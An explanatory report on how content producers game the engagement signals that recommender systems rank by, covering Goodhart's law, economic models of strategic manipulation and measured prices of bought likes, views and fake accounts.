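# What makes an engagement proxy robust or fragile to strategic content producers

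## What is an engagement proxy, and how do producers act on it?

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts or products a person sees on a platform, and in what order. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X each use one because they hold far more material than anyone could look through. Platforms usually say they aim to put first what the user will enjoy or value. YouTube, for example, lists long-term viewer satisfaction on its help pages as one of its algorithm's two goals. Platforms can't record enjoyment directly, but they can record whether people click, how long they watch, whether they press "like", whether they come back the next day and how they answer surveys. Each of these is a signal. An engagement proxy is the signal, or weighted sum of signals, that a platform uses to rank content in place of enjoyment.

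A video's rank determines how many people it reaches, and often how much its maker earns, so anyone who makes or promotes content has good reason to find out what the proxy rewards. A strategic producer is one who adapts content to score higher on the proxy. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes creators shifting towards formats and topics known to draw high engagement, for instance because they are sensational or emotionally charged. Some producers do this reluctantly. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes a leaked Facebook document reporting that political parties in the EU felt a change to the algorithm had forced them into more negative messages.

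### Why platforms rank by predicted signals

A platform has to order its content before the user has reacted to any of it, so it ranks by predictions. On its transparency pages, Meta describes how it does this for Facebook's Feed. The system collects recent posts from the user's friends, groups and followed pages. It then uses more than 100 models to predict how likely the user is to comment on each post, share it, watch it and so on. It combines these predictions into one relevance score and sorts the posts by that score. Meta says it uses many predictions because no single one is a perfect gauge of value.

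The combining step is often simple arithmetic. Milli and colleagues reproduce a formula for TikTok from leaked documents:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(playtime) × E(playtime) + w(play) × P(play)

Here P is the predicted probability that the user will do something, E(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and each w is a weight chosen by the platform. In an invented example that ignores the other terms, a like has a weight of 20 and each second of viewing has a weight of 0.1. A video with a 5% chance of a like and 20 expected seconds scores 1 + 2 = 3. A second video with a 2% chance of a like and 30 expected seconds scores 0.4 + 3 = 3.4 and ranks first. If the platform triples the weight on likes, the scores become 5 and 4.2, and the order flips although neither video has changed. Producers therefore watch the weights closely.

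X ranks in much the same way. It published the code behind its main feed in January 2026, as reported in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The accompanying documentation, xAI's *X algorithm*, describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. YouTube denies having a set formula. Its blog post about recommendations says the importance of each signal varies with the viewer, so a share counts for little when it comes from someone who shares everything.

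Platforms don't predict enjoyment itself because a model needs examples to learn from, and *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) notes that platforms have little or no data on how much users actually gain from what they see. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) likewise treats engagement as a measurable but imperfect stand-in for something platforms rarely measure. Platforms instead assume that what people choose is what they want, which economists call revealed preference. In the 2022 paper's model, this assumption is sound if users make every decision deliberately, but it can fail when impulse influences their decisions.

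YouTube's blog post describes its author staying up late to watch hours of random videos, then regretting not having spent the time learning a language or practising a recipe. Because people can regret what they watch, Milli and colleagues define an item's true value as the value the user would put on it upon reflection, as opposed to an immediate, automatic preference. This reflective value is the standard for judging a proxy.

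Proxies fall short of this standard even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Meta asked random viewers of Reels, Facebook's short videos, how well the video they had just seen matched their interests, then compared the answers with the rules of thumb it had been using to infer interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) reports that those rules had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that slightly more than half of the videos they marked as true interests were not.

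### The signals compared

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) came out of a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. It divides what platforms measure into six types. Engagement is an action a user takes on an item. Retention measures whether each user actively chooses to use the platform at all. An item-level survey asks about one piece of content, while a user-level survey asks about the platform or the user's experience as a whole. Quality metrics are scores for an item that don't depend on who is viewing it, such as a spam or toxicity score. User controls are settings such as "follow", "block" or "see less like this". This report compares five signals from three of these types.

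| Signal | What the platform records | Type | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | A user opens an item | Engagement | One item |
| Like | A user presses a button, usually in view of others | Engagement | One item |
| Watch time | Seconds spent on a video | Engagement | One item |
| Return visit | A user comes back, counted in sessions or in daily or monthly active users | Retention | One user |
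| Item-level survey | An answer to a question such as "is this item worth your time?" | Item-level survey | One item |

The last column matters because it affects how easily a platform can credit a producer. A platform can credit a click to whoever made the video. A return visit is harder to credit because the person may have seen two hundred videos the day before.

Platforms usually put survey questions to a random sample of users, whereas anyone can click or like at any time, and a small fraction of users accounts for much of the total. Because the sample is small, the platform trains a model on the answers to predict how other users would respond. For Reels, Meta shows some viewers a single question with a five-point scale, reduces the answers to two classes and fits a small model that estimates the probability of a favourable answer for any user and video. The ranking formula uses that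 estimate alongside predicted likes and watch time. The wording of the question matters too. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, asks users whether they intend to return for similar content, and finds that their answers predict next-day retention better than answers to surveys about immediate satisfaction.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four things that a statement such as "YouTube maximises watch time" could mean. Watch time could be a goal for the whole company, a target for a team over six to twelve months, a test result that decides whether a new feature launches, or a term in the ranking formula. Only the ranking formula applies directly to a producer's video. Retention mostly matters at the higher levels, where it influences which terms go into the formula and how much weight they get.

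### Three ways to raise a signal

Suppose Ana and Ben each post a video on the day of a big Wimbledon match, and a platform will give its one slot to the video with more clicks by the evening. Both videos show a fan in a bedroom talking about the match, both have honest titles, and each is on track to get 50 clicks from people who like that kind of video. Ben wants the slot and has three ways to get 30 more clicks.

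Ben can manufacture clicks by paying a service whose automated accounts click on his video. He can induce them with a title and thumbnail that promise footage of the match. Thirty more people then click, find Ben in his bedroom and leave. YouTube's blog post describes a tennis fan who had this problem in 2011. Or he can improve the video by licensing real footage and saying so in the title, and 30 more people click and see the footage they wanted.

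| What Ben does | Clicks recorded | Clicks by real people | People who got what they came for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactures clicks | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Induces clicks | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Improves the video | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The platform records only the first column of numbers. In every case Ben has 80 clicks to Ana's 50, so he gets the slot. Ana can also raise her clicks tomorrow, and licensing footage is unlikely to be the cheapest way for her to do it.

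Improving the video is quality investment, which is effort that raises the proxy by making the content better for the user. Manufacturing and inducing clicks are both gaming, which is effort that raises the proxy while leaving the user's enjoyment unchanged or lower. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) builds a model around this distinction. In one of its examples, a platform counts retweets without checking whether the retweeter added a comment. A writer can earn retweets through time-consuming work such as fact-checking, or by changing a few words to make the post more offensive, which draws retweets with comments. The platform's measure is the sum of the two efforts, so a score of 10 could be all quality, all provocation or any mixture, as when a careful article has a lurid headline. The paper assumes that gaming is always an easier way to raise engagement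 than improving quality, and it counts as gaming only what leaves users worse off. The definition used here also includes gaming that doesn't affect users, such as having bots click on Ben's video.

Platforms have rules against the cruder methods. YouTube's *Fake engagement policy* forbids buying views or inflating them with automated systems, and its *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies* forbid titles and thumbnails that promise something the video does not contain. However, *Strategic Classification* (2015), an early formal treatment of the problem, uses the word "gaming" only for methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. One example is asking viewers to press "like", which can raise the count without improving anything and which YouTube expressly allows. X has become less tolerant of such requests. In *X updates its engagement bait detection*, Hutchinson (2026)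 reported in July that X was using its Grok AI system to remove accounts from its revenue-share programme if they solicit engagement.

A standard based on viewers' enjoyment also misses harm to creators. A viewer may enjoy a reposted clip as much as the original, but the repost harms whoever made the original. In October, YouTube cut the reach of aggregator accounts on Shorts, its short-video feed, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content*.

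*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) explains why it is hard for a platform to work out from its data which method Ben used. Improvement changes the thing the platform is trying to predict, while gaming changes only the prediction. To tell them apart, the platform would have to know how much the user would have enjoyed the content if the producer had acted differently, which click counts don't show. Checks on accounts might catch the bots, and viewing times would reveal the false title, because the 30 disappointed users leave within seconds. YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012 largely for this reason. But Ben can also manufacture, induce or earn viewing time.

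### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

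*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which have counterparts in recommender systems. In the regressional form, choosing the highest score also selects for luck, so the most-clicked video of the day probably owes part of its lead to chance. In the extremal form, the link between the measure and the goal fails at unusual values. More viewing may go with more enjoyment on an ordinary evening, but not for someone still watching at four in the morning. In the causal form, the party using the measure breaks the link by its own action, as a platform might if it made videos play automatically and then interpreted the extra viewing as extra enjoyment.

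None of these needs a strategic producer, but the adversarial form does. In it, an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever relies on the measure causes the collapse. The agent need not be malicious; Ben only wants an audience. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In one, the agent already has its own purpose and exploits the measure to serve it, like a political campaign that wants its message in front of voters. In the other, whoever relies on the measure creates the motive by attaching a reward to it. They call this the cobra effect, after a perhaps apocryphal story in which British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A programme that pays creators according to engagement carries the same risk.

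El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur, with frequent large gaps favouring the strong form. Producers looking for the easiest way to get clicks could plausibly create such gaps.

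Five properties are relevant to how much room a signal leaves for gaming. The difficulty of faking a signal is how hard it is for a producer to raise it by gaming, which Milli and colleagues formalise as strategy-robustness. Delay is the time between a user seeing an item and the platform recording the signal, from a moment for a click to a day or more for a return visit. Dependence on reflection is how far the signal comes from considered judgement rather than reflex. Combination is whether the platform ranks by the signal alone or adds it to others. Visibility is how much producers can learn about what counts. X publishes its ranking code, while Meta deliberately limits what it discloses about the signals it uses to identify problematic posts.

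## When does gaming a proxy harm users?

Gaming raises a signal without making the content better. In the model that Milli and colleagues built to study ranking weights, a signal that is hard to game benefits producers but leaves users no better off than one that is easy to game, provided that gaming is equally hard for all producers and doesn't make the content worse. If either condition fails, users can lose a great deal.

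### A contest between two producers

The model has one user and two producers, each with one item. Call the producers Ana and Ben again, but suppose this time that Ana's video is the one the user would value more on reflection. The platform ranks the two videos by a weighted sum of predicted signals. Each prediction has four parts:

predicted signal = value + bias + noise + gaming effort

Value is the video's reflective value, which is the same whichever signal the platform uses. Bias is specific to a signal and a video, and covers everything else that makes the user more or less likely to click on that video or rate it highly. Suppose Ana's video has a value of 1 and Ben's a value of 0.5, but Ben's subject attracts impulsive clicks that add 0.3 to his click prediction. Ana then leads by 0.5 in value but only 0.2 in predicted clicks. If viewers are also slightly generous to Ana in a survey,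 her lead there might be 0.6.

A signal's value-faithfulness (VF) is the expected gap between the better item's prediction and the worse item's prediction before anyone games. A like usually has higher VF than a click, because people click on many things they turn out not to value.

Noise is random error in the prediction. Each signal in the model has its own noise variance, which is larger for signals with little data, such as surveys. Gaming effort, written e, is whatever a producer adds to the prediction without changing the video's value. The producer's cost of effort on a signal is ½ × A × e², so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. A is the signal's strategy-robustness, and a higher A makes any given amount of gaming more costly.

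Ranking first is worth 1 to each producer, so a producer's payoff is the probability of ranking first minus the cost of gaming. The model measures the user's welfare as the probability that Ana's video ranks first. A platform that chose the top video by coin toss would score 0.5.

### Why the efforts cancel

A producer keeps adding effort until the next bit costs as much as it brings in. The cost of a little more effort on a signal is A × e. The gain is the signal's weight, w, times the chance that the contest is close enough for a small push to decide it. Milli and colleagues write that chance as f(w·VF). Here w·VF is Ana's total lead, which is the sum of each signal's weight times its value-faithfulness, and f is the height of the bell curve of noise at that point. Setting cost equal to gain yields the effort at equilibrium, the state in which neither producer gains by changing strategy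 while the other stands still:

effort on a signal = f(w·VF) × w ÷ A

With several signals, this becomes the paper's formula f(w·VF)A⁻¹w, which is the same for Ana and Ben. A small push by Ana widens the gap exactly as much as the same push by Ben narrows it, and the push is equally hard for both, so they choose the same effort. Their efforts cancel when the platform compares the totals, so Ana's chance of ranking first is the same as if nobody had gamed.

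However, neither producer gains by stopping alone. Suppose the platform ranks by clicks alone, Ana has a natural lead of 0.2, the noise variance is 0.5 and the gaming cost is 1. Both producers exert an effort of 0.39, almost twice Ana's natural lead, and Ana ranks first with probability 0.58. If she stopped gaming while Ben continued, that probability would fall to 0.42, so she would save 0.08 in costs but lose 0.16 in expected reach.

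If clicks become nine times as costly to game, effort falls to 0.04 and the cost to each producer drops from 0.076 to 0.008, but Ana's chance stays at 0.58. Greater strategy-robustness here reduces the producers' wasted effort without helping the user.

For users, then, the best weights depend only on the other two properties. Milli and colleagues prove that each signal's weight should be proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by its noise variance. Even a very faithful signal can warrant only a modest weight if the platform predicts it badly. Milli and colleagues also tested weights derived this way on links shared on Facebook.

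### A click and a survey

As an invented example, suppose clicks have a value-faithfulness of 0.2, a noise variance of 0.5 and a gaming cost of 1, while an item-level survey has a value-faithfulness of 0.6, a noise variance of 2 and a gaming cost of 9. The survey is more faithful to value and harder to game, but noisier. The predictions are best read as scores on an arbitrary scale, not as probabilities.

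| Ranking by | Chance that the better video ranks first | Gaming cost per producer |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks alone | 0.58 | 0.076 |
| Survey alone | 0.62 | 0.002 |
| Equal weights | 0.64 | 0.016 |
| User-optimal weights (57% clicks, 43% survey) | 0.64 | 0.023 |

We can check the third row by giving each signal a weight of 0.5. Ana's lead is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. The difference between the two producers' noise has a variance of 2 × (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2) = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.12. Ana's lead is 0.36 standard deviations, so if the noise is normally distributed, she stays ahead with probability 0.64.

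The mixture beats either signal alone because the two errors are independent and partly average out. The weights that are best for the user favour clicks, the less faithful signal, because 0.2 ÷ 0.5 is more than 0.6 ÷ 2. They improve on equal weights by only a tenth of a percentage point, but raise producers' costs by almost half. Producers would be best off with almost all the weight on the survey. A platform that cared about both groups would have to compromise, and in this example it could spare producers a good deal of effort while leaving the user only slightly worse off.

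When noise is very high, gaming isn't worth the effort because luck largely determines the ranking. With a noise variance of 50, ranking by clicks would cost each producer less than 0.001, but Ana would come first only 51% of the time. Milli and colleagues argue that producers also game less when noise is very low, because a small amount of gaming then rarely changes the order.

That second claim holds only if overtaking the better producer takes more effort than it is worth to the worse one. If the noise variance of clicks fell to 0.0005, the formula would predict almost no gaming. But Ben could then overcome Ana's lead of 0.2 with an effort of 0.3 and win nearly every time, and that effort would subtract only 0.045 from his payoff. He would do so, so the outcome with almost no gaming isn't an equilibrium. The paper's proof fails here because its test for profitable deviations has the correct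 sign only for the better producer. The noise in the click-and-survey example is high enough for the formula to hold.

### When one producer games more cheaply

Ana's and Ben's efforts cancel only if gaming costs them the same. In practice, one producer may have a marketing team, a network of accounts that repost everything, or fewer scruples. Suppose Ben can game clicks at a quarter of Ana's cost, and the platform ranks by clicks alone. In the new equilibrium, Ben exerts four times as much effort as Ana, 1.23 to her 0.31. Ana's natural lead of 0.2 becomes a deficit of 0.72, and her chance of ranking first falls from 0.58 to about 0.24, so ranking the two at random would serve the user better.

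Strategy-robustness now matters a great deal to the user. If Ben has the same fourfold advantage in gaming the survey, and the platform ranks by the survey alone, Ana's chance falls only from 0.62 to 0.61, because surveys in this example are so hard to game that even Ben does little of it. With equal weights, her chance is 0.54. A platform that followed the theorem without checking its assumption would have picked the weights that were best for the user when gaming was equally hard for Ana and Ben. Those weights yield 0.49, slightly worse than chance, because they rely heavily on clicks.

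It doesn't always harm users when some producers can game more easily than others. If Ana had the fourfold advantage instead, her chance under clicks alone would rise to 0.83, and gaming would help the user find the better video. The risk to users comes from producers who are good at gaming but less good at making things people value.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example that shows why a designer can correct for gaming when everyone can game equally easily, but not when some can do it more easily than others. Applicants have true scores from 1 to 100, and those with 50 or more deserve to pass. Anyone can inflate their score, but adding three points takes as much effort as passing is worth. If the pass mark is 50, applicants with 48 or 49 will inflate their scores and pass. Raising the pass mark to 52 prevents this,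 because an applicant with 49 would need three extra points and gain nothing overall. Applicants with 50 or 51 need only one or two, so they still find it worthwhile. Everyone is then classified correctly, although some deserving applicants have to inflate their scores to pass.

Suppose some applicants can inflate their scores with half the effort others need. With a pass mark of 52, these applicants get in with true scores as low as 47. A pass mark of 55 sorts them correctly but shuts out other applicants with true scores of 50, 51 or 52. No single pass mark works for both groups.

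Few studies directly measure differences in the effort that gaming takes. Milli and colleagues call strategy-robustness perhaps the hardest of their three properties to estimate. A platform can estimate value-faithfulness by asking users which items they valued and comparing how often a behaviour occurs on those items and on the rest. It can estimate noise by retraining its model on different samples of the data. To estimate strategy-robustness, it must foresee how producers will respond, and producers take time to learn tricks from one another. Milli and colleagues suggest relying on interviews and producers' public statements.

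The best quantitative evidence comes from outside recommender systems. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018) describes a field experiment in Kenya in which an app recorded how people used their phones and paid them for particular behaviours, such as sending texts in the evening. The size of each person's response showed how hard that behaviour was to change. People differed substantially in their ability to game, and those who considered themselves tech-savvy found it easier.

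The cost of gaming differed even more between behaviours than between people. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a later version of the study, lists an estimated cost for each behaviour in its appendix, in cents per squared action. The estimate is 0.03 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. Some behaviours that participants hardly changed have estimates in the millions. These figures come from phone users in Nairobi, not video producers, and can't be applied to clicks and surveys. But the experiment supports the assumption behind the harm in Ben's case, that when people have a reason to game a measure, some are much better at it than others.

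### Reacting less to the data

Because of Ben's advantage, a high score could reflect a good video or a producer who is good at getting clicks, and the platform observes only the total. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) study this problem in general and ask what someone who relies on the data should do about it. One of their applications is a search engine that ranks websites whose owners differ in their skill at search engine optimisation, which means making a page rank higher.

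In their model, each agent has a natural action, η, which is what the designer would see if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability, γ. The designer observes an action x and responds with an allocation:

allocation = β × x + a constant

For a platform, the allocation could be the size of the audience it gives a video. The designer wants the allocation to match η as closely as possible and measures failure by the average squared error. The number β is how strongly the allocation reacts to the data. Agents know β and game in proportion to it:

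x = η + m × β × γ

Here m is how easy the action is for everyone to manipulate. Because of the product βγ, the more the designer relies on the data, the more of the variation in x comes from gaming ability instead of merit.

Suppose m is 1, Ana has a natural action of 2 and no gaming ability, and Ben has a natural action of 1 and a gaming ability of 2. If β is 1, the designer sees 2 for Ana and 3 for Ben, which is the wrong order. If β is 0.4, Ben adds only 0.8, so the designer sees 2 for Ana and 1.8 for Ben, and reacting less has restored the right order. If both had a gaming ability of 2, Ana would stay ahead by 1 at any β, and the designer could subtract the common amount through the constant.

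Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, finds the same division in a model with many measures. If everyone has the same ability to distort a measure, readers of the score can subtract the distortion. But if some people can distort it more than others, readers can't tell a strong candidate who games little from a weaker one who games a lot. Other things being equal, the best score gives less weight to measures where this ability varies more.

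A naive designer studies data from before anyone had a reason to game, finds that x equals η, and sets β to 1. Agents then start gaming, which makes the data less informative, and the designer re-estimates β. In Frankel and Kartik's worked example, where η and γ are uncorrelated, both have a variance of 1, and m is 1, the successive estimates of β go from 1 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61, and eventually settle at about 0.68. At this fixed point, the designer is making the best use of the data that the rule itself generates. A platform that regularly retrains its models on recent data would tend to end up there.

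The paper's main result is that the designer should set β lower than its value at any fixed point with a positive β. Exactly one β is best, and it is positive. A fresh regression on the data it produces would give a higher β. In the example, the best β is 0.59, and the regression would give 0.74.

The reason lies in two kinds of error. One comes from the data, because gaming has mixed merit with skill. The other comes from failing to make the best use of the data. The paper's formulas give these values for the example:

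| Rule | β | Error from muddled data | Error from imperfect use of the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Best rule | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

At the fixed point, the error from imperfect use is at its minimum of zero, so reducing β slightly from there barely increases it. The reduction also discourages gaming, which immediately reduces the other error. Some reduction in β is therefore always worthwhile. The naive rule does no better here than ignoring the data.

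The gain over the fixed point is modest in this case, but it can be much larger when those who are better at gaming tend to have less merit. Frankel and Kartik consider this plausible on a sales platform, where sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. In an extreme version, the fixed point is almost as bad as ignoring the data, while the best rule is almost perfect.

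### Why the better rule is hard to keep

The designer has to commit to the lower β despite a constant temptation to raise it. An engineer looking at data collected under the best rule would see that raising β to 0.74 cuts the error from 0.29 to 0.26, but that gain would last only until producers adjusted. The error would then rise to 0.37, which is worse than the 0.32 at the fixed point. A two-week experiment could well record the improvement and miss the producers' response.

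Competition makes commitment harder. Frankel and Kartik point out that a large search engine can underuse a signal because websites game its rules in particular, whereas a bank with many competitors would only put itself at a disadvantage by underusing credit scores. Large video platforms seem closer to the search engine, although producers who post the same clip on all of them will respond to some average of their rules.

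Braverman and Garg find the same difficulty with a different remedy. In the pass-mark example, the designer could replace the sharp cut-off with a lottery in which the chance of passing rises so gently with the score that gaining an extra point is never worth the effort. Nobody would then game the score, but the designer would do best by going back to a sharp cut-off, because no scores would be inflated. They prove that the designer has this incentive under any lottery that is more accurate than every fixed rule.

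The paper suggests making the data noisier instead, for instance by restricting what the designer can see, since that is easier to stick to. It gives examples with unequal gaming costs in which extra noise makes decisions both more accurate and fairer between groups. But extra noise may achieve little, as in Ana's case. Raising the noise variance of clicks from 0.5 to 50 reduces the effect of Ben's fourfold advantage and raises her chance from 0.24, but only to just over 0.50.

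Some experimental evidence supports planning for gaming in advance. In the Kenyan study, Björkegren and colleagues used the measured costs to train rules that anticipated gaming, then compared them with standard rules. Revealing the rules to participants reduced the standard rules' accuracy by 17% on average and the adjusted rules' accuracy by 6%.

The advice needs adapting for a ranking. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the allocation is a quantity, so halving β halves the response. In a ranking by weighted sum, halving every weight changes neither the order nor the incentive to game it. A platform can react less only by moving weight from signals that are easy to game to signals that are hard to game, or by making reach depend less steeply on rank. Frankel and Kartik themselves reach the first of these solutions for decisions based on several kinds of data.

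Their result also depends on what the designer wants, and the advice can reverse if gaming ability is itself worth rewarding. When m equals 1 and the two traits are uncorrelated, the advice reverses once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer is trying to match. A platform might believe that people who write good titles also tend to make good videos, but it would need evidence for that.

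### When gaming spoils the content

The analysis so far assumes that gaming changes a video's position but not the video itself. That is true of Ben's bots, but not of a misleading title, which wastes the time of everyone who believes it, or of an article made more offensive to attract angry comments. If Ana and Ben both do this to the same degree, their efforts still cancel out and the better video ranks first as often as before, but the user enjoys it less. Milli and colleagues can't detect this loss because their measure of user welfare counts only which item ranks first. Immorlica and colleagues make the loss central to their model.

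We can extend the click example to compare these possibilities. Ana's video still has a value of 1 and Ben's 0.5, the platform ranks by clicks alone, and the user watches whichever video comes first. In the case where gaming spoils the content, we assume that each unit of gaming effort lowers the video's value by 0.5 and that the user finds out only after clicking.

| Case | Chance that Ana ranks first | Average value to the user |
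|---|---|---|
| Nobody games | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Wasted effort: equal costs, content unharmed | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Muddled ranking: Ben games at a quarter of the cost | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Spoiled content: equal costs, gaming lowers value | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Muddled ranking and spoiled content | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The losses compound because the producer who games the proxy most easily also damages his own video the most, and users are most likely to see that video. A platform that checked only whether better videos outranked worse ones would notice the errors in the ranking but miss the drop in quality, since every video can get worse while the order stays the same. To detect the drop, it would need to know how much users enjoyed what they watched, not just which of two videos they preferred.

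## How cheaply can clicks and likes be obtained without pleasing anyone?

Milli and colleagues' model takes as given the money or effort needed to game a signal. For clicks and likes, public price lists show some of this, because web shops sell them by the thousand. A producer can also get them from real users for almost nothing, with a misleading title or a simple request.

### What bought signals cost

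These shops are easy to find. hack.lu's *Fake Likes, Real Risks* (2025) describes an analysis of 881 that sell likes, followers and other engagement to customers in the EU. *Fake engagement* (August 2026), from the security company Surfshark, compares two shops' prices for five large platforms. It gives no price for clicks, but the nearest equivalent is a view on a video platform. The last column of the table applies these prices to Ben, who needed 30 more clicks to overtake Ana.

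| Signal | Price per 1,000 | Price of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| View | $1.40 (TikTok) to $6.70 (YouTube) | $0.04 to $0.20 |
| Like | About $10 to $25 | $0.30 to $0.75 |
| Share | $17 (YouTube) to $68 (TikTok) | $0.51 to $2.04 |
| Comment | $93 (YouTube) to $287 (Facebook) | $2.79 to $8.61 |

Software can produce views and likes automatically, but comments have to be written. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, found that comments cost several times as much as views or likes and attributed this to the labour involved. The gap was much wider in a 2022 study cited in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, where €10 bought about 90,000 views or 200 comments, so one comment cost as much as 450 views.

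The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga regularly buys social media engagement to test what providers deliver. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, in autumn 2025, when the researchers registered 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and bought engagement for them from ten providers. About 30,000 fake accounts delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. The reported cost was €252, or about a quarter of a cent per item. That figure is uncertain because the summary attributes the same €252 to a separate test with paid adverts, but even if the true cost was ten times higher, each item cost less than three cents.

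The researchers also priced a standard basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers, and checked how much of the engagement they bought was still online after four weeks. The basket prices below come from PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, and the other figures come from the 2026 report.

| Platform | Basket price, 2025 | Still online after four weeks, 2024 | Still online after four weeks, 2025 |
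|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | €1.41 | Not tested | 100% |
| Instagram | €1.73 | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | €2.36 | Almost 100% | 68% or 83% |
| Facebook | €2.73 | 93% | 79% |
| VKontakte | €3.52 | 99% | 70% |
| YouTube | €12.05 | 79% | 56% |
| X | €12.08 | 62% | 43% |

TikTok has two figures because the report's text and table give different numbers. With either figure, every platform tested in both years removed more in 2025 than in 2024. The two that removed the most, X and YouTube, were by far the most expensive to manipulate. This suggests that enforcement raises prices, since providers have to replace what the platform deletes, but seven platforms are too few to establish it. The pattern also doesn't hold for every signal, since €10 still bought about 156,000 views on X.

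Deleting fake accounts doesn't necessarily delete their engagement. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed 96% of the fake accounts, but 70% of their engagement stayed up. On average, providers delivered about 76% of an order within 72 hours, down from 96% the year before. Removal can also come too late. Ben's contest with Ana ends the same evening, so he wouldn't mind if his extra clicks disappeared a few weeks later.

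The researchers could count the likes that remained on a post, but they couldn't see how the ranking system treated them. A platform might display a suspicious like but ignore it when ranking posts. The prices therefore show what it costs a producer to raise the public count, and buying reach may cost more.

### What a fake account costs

A fake like usually needs an account, and most platforms ask new users to confirm a phone number by text message. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell these confirmations. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks their daily price for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge reports that the average price in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia.

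The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. Verification can apparently make an account about sixty times more expensive. But this does little to protect a platform that accepts accounts from everywhere, because a producer can buy Russian accounts and use them to like a video in Tokyo. The index provides some evidence of this. In the month before national elections, prices rose by 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, where a foreign account stands out because users can see which country its phone number comes from. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram.

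When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts with purchased phone numbers, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM, since many platforms now block cheap virtual numbers.

Even a reliable account adds little to the price of a like, because the seller can reuse the account. In the NATO experiment, each fake account delivered an average of about three items to this one customer alone. The seller pays to pass a phone check once per account, and can spread that cost over all the likes the account gives before the platform removes it.

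### Inducing a click

Ben can also get clicks from real people. Users decide whether to click before they see the content, based on the title, the thumbnail and perhaps the producer's reputation. A click therefore measures how attractive the content looked beforehand. Clickbait is the practice of making content look better than it is. Rewriting a title takes Ben a minute, and checks for fake accounts won't catch it.

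*Cleaning Up News Feed Spam* (Owens and Turitzin, 2014) describes an extreme case, in which Facebook posts claimed to link to a photo album but sent people to a page containing only adverts. Facebook learned to detect these posts by checking how often people who had visited a link went on to like or share the post. When it showed fewer of them in early tests, clicks on links leading away from Facebook rose by 5%. The company took this as a sign that people found the remaining links more relevant and trustworthy. If so, the deceptive links had been reducing clicks on honest publishers' links as well as wasting users' time.

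The damage can take a long time to show up in a platform's figures. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The most important of these terms targeted clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show adverts. After one month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. The ranking without these terms could easily have looked better in a two-week test before launch.

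### Soliciting a like

A like has an advantage over a click because it usually comes after the user has seen the content. The thirty people who clicked on Ben's false title and found him in his bedroom are unlikely to press "like". But pressing the button takes almost no effort, so many people will do it if asked. Platforms call such requests like-baiting, a form of engagement bait.

Owens and Turitzin report that users surveyed by Facebook rated like-baiting posts 15% less relevant, on average, than other posts with a similar number of likes, comments and shares. A platform that ranked posts by those counts would treat both kinds about equally. Pages that beg for likes may also publish worse material, though, so the request itself may not account for the whole 15%.

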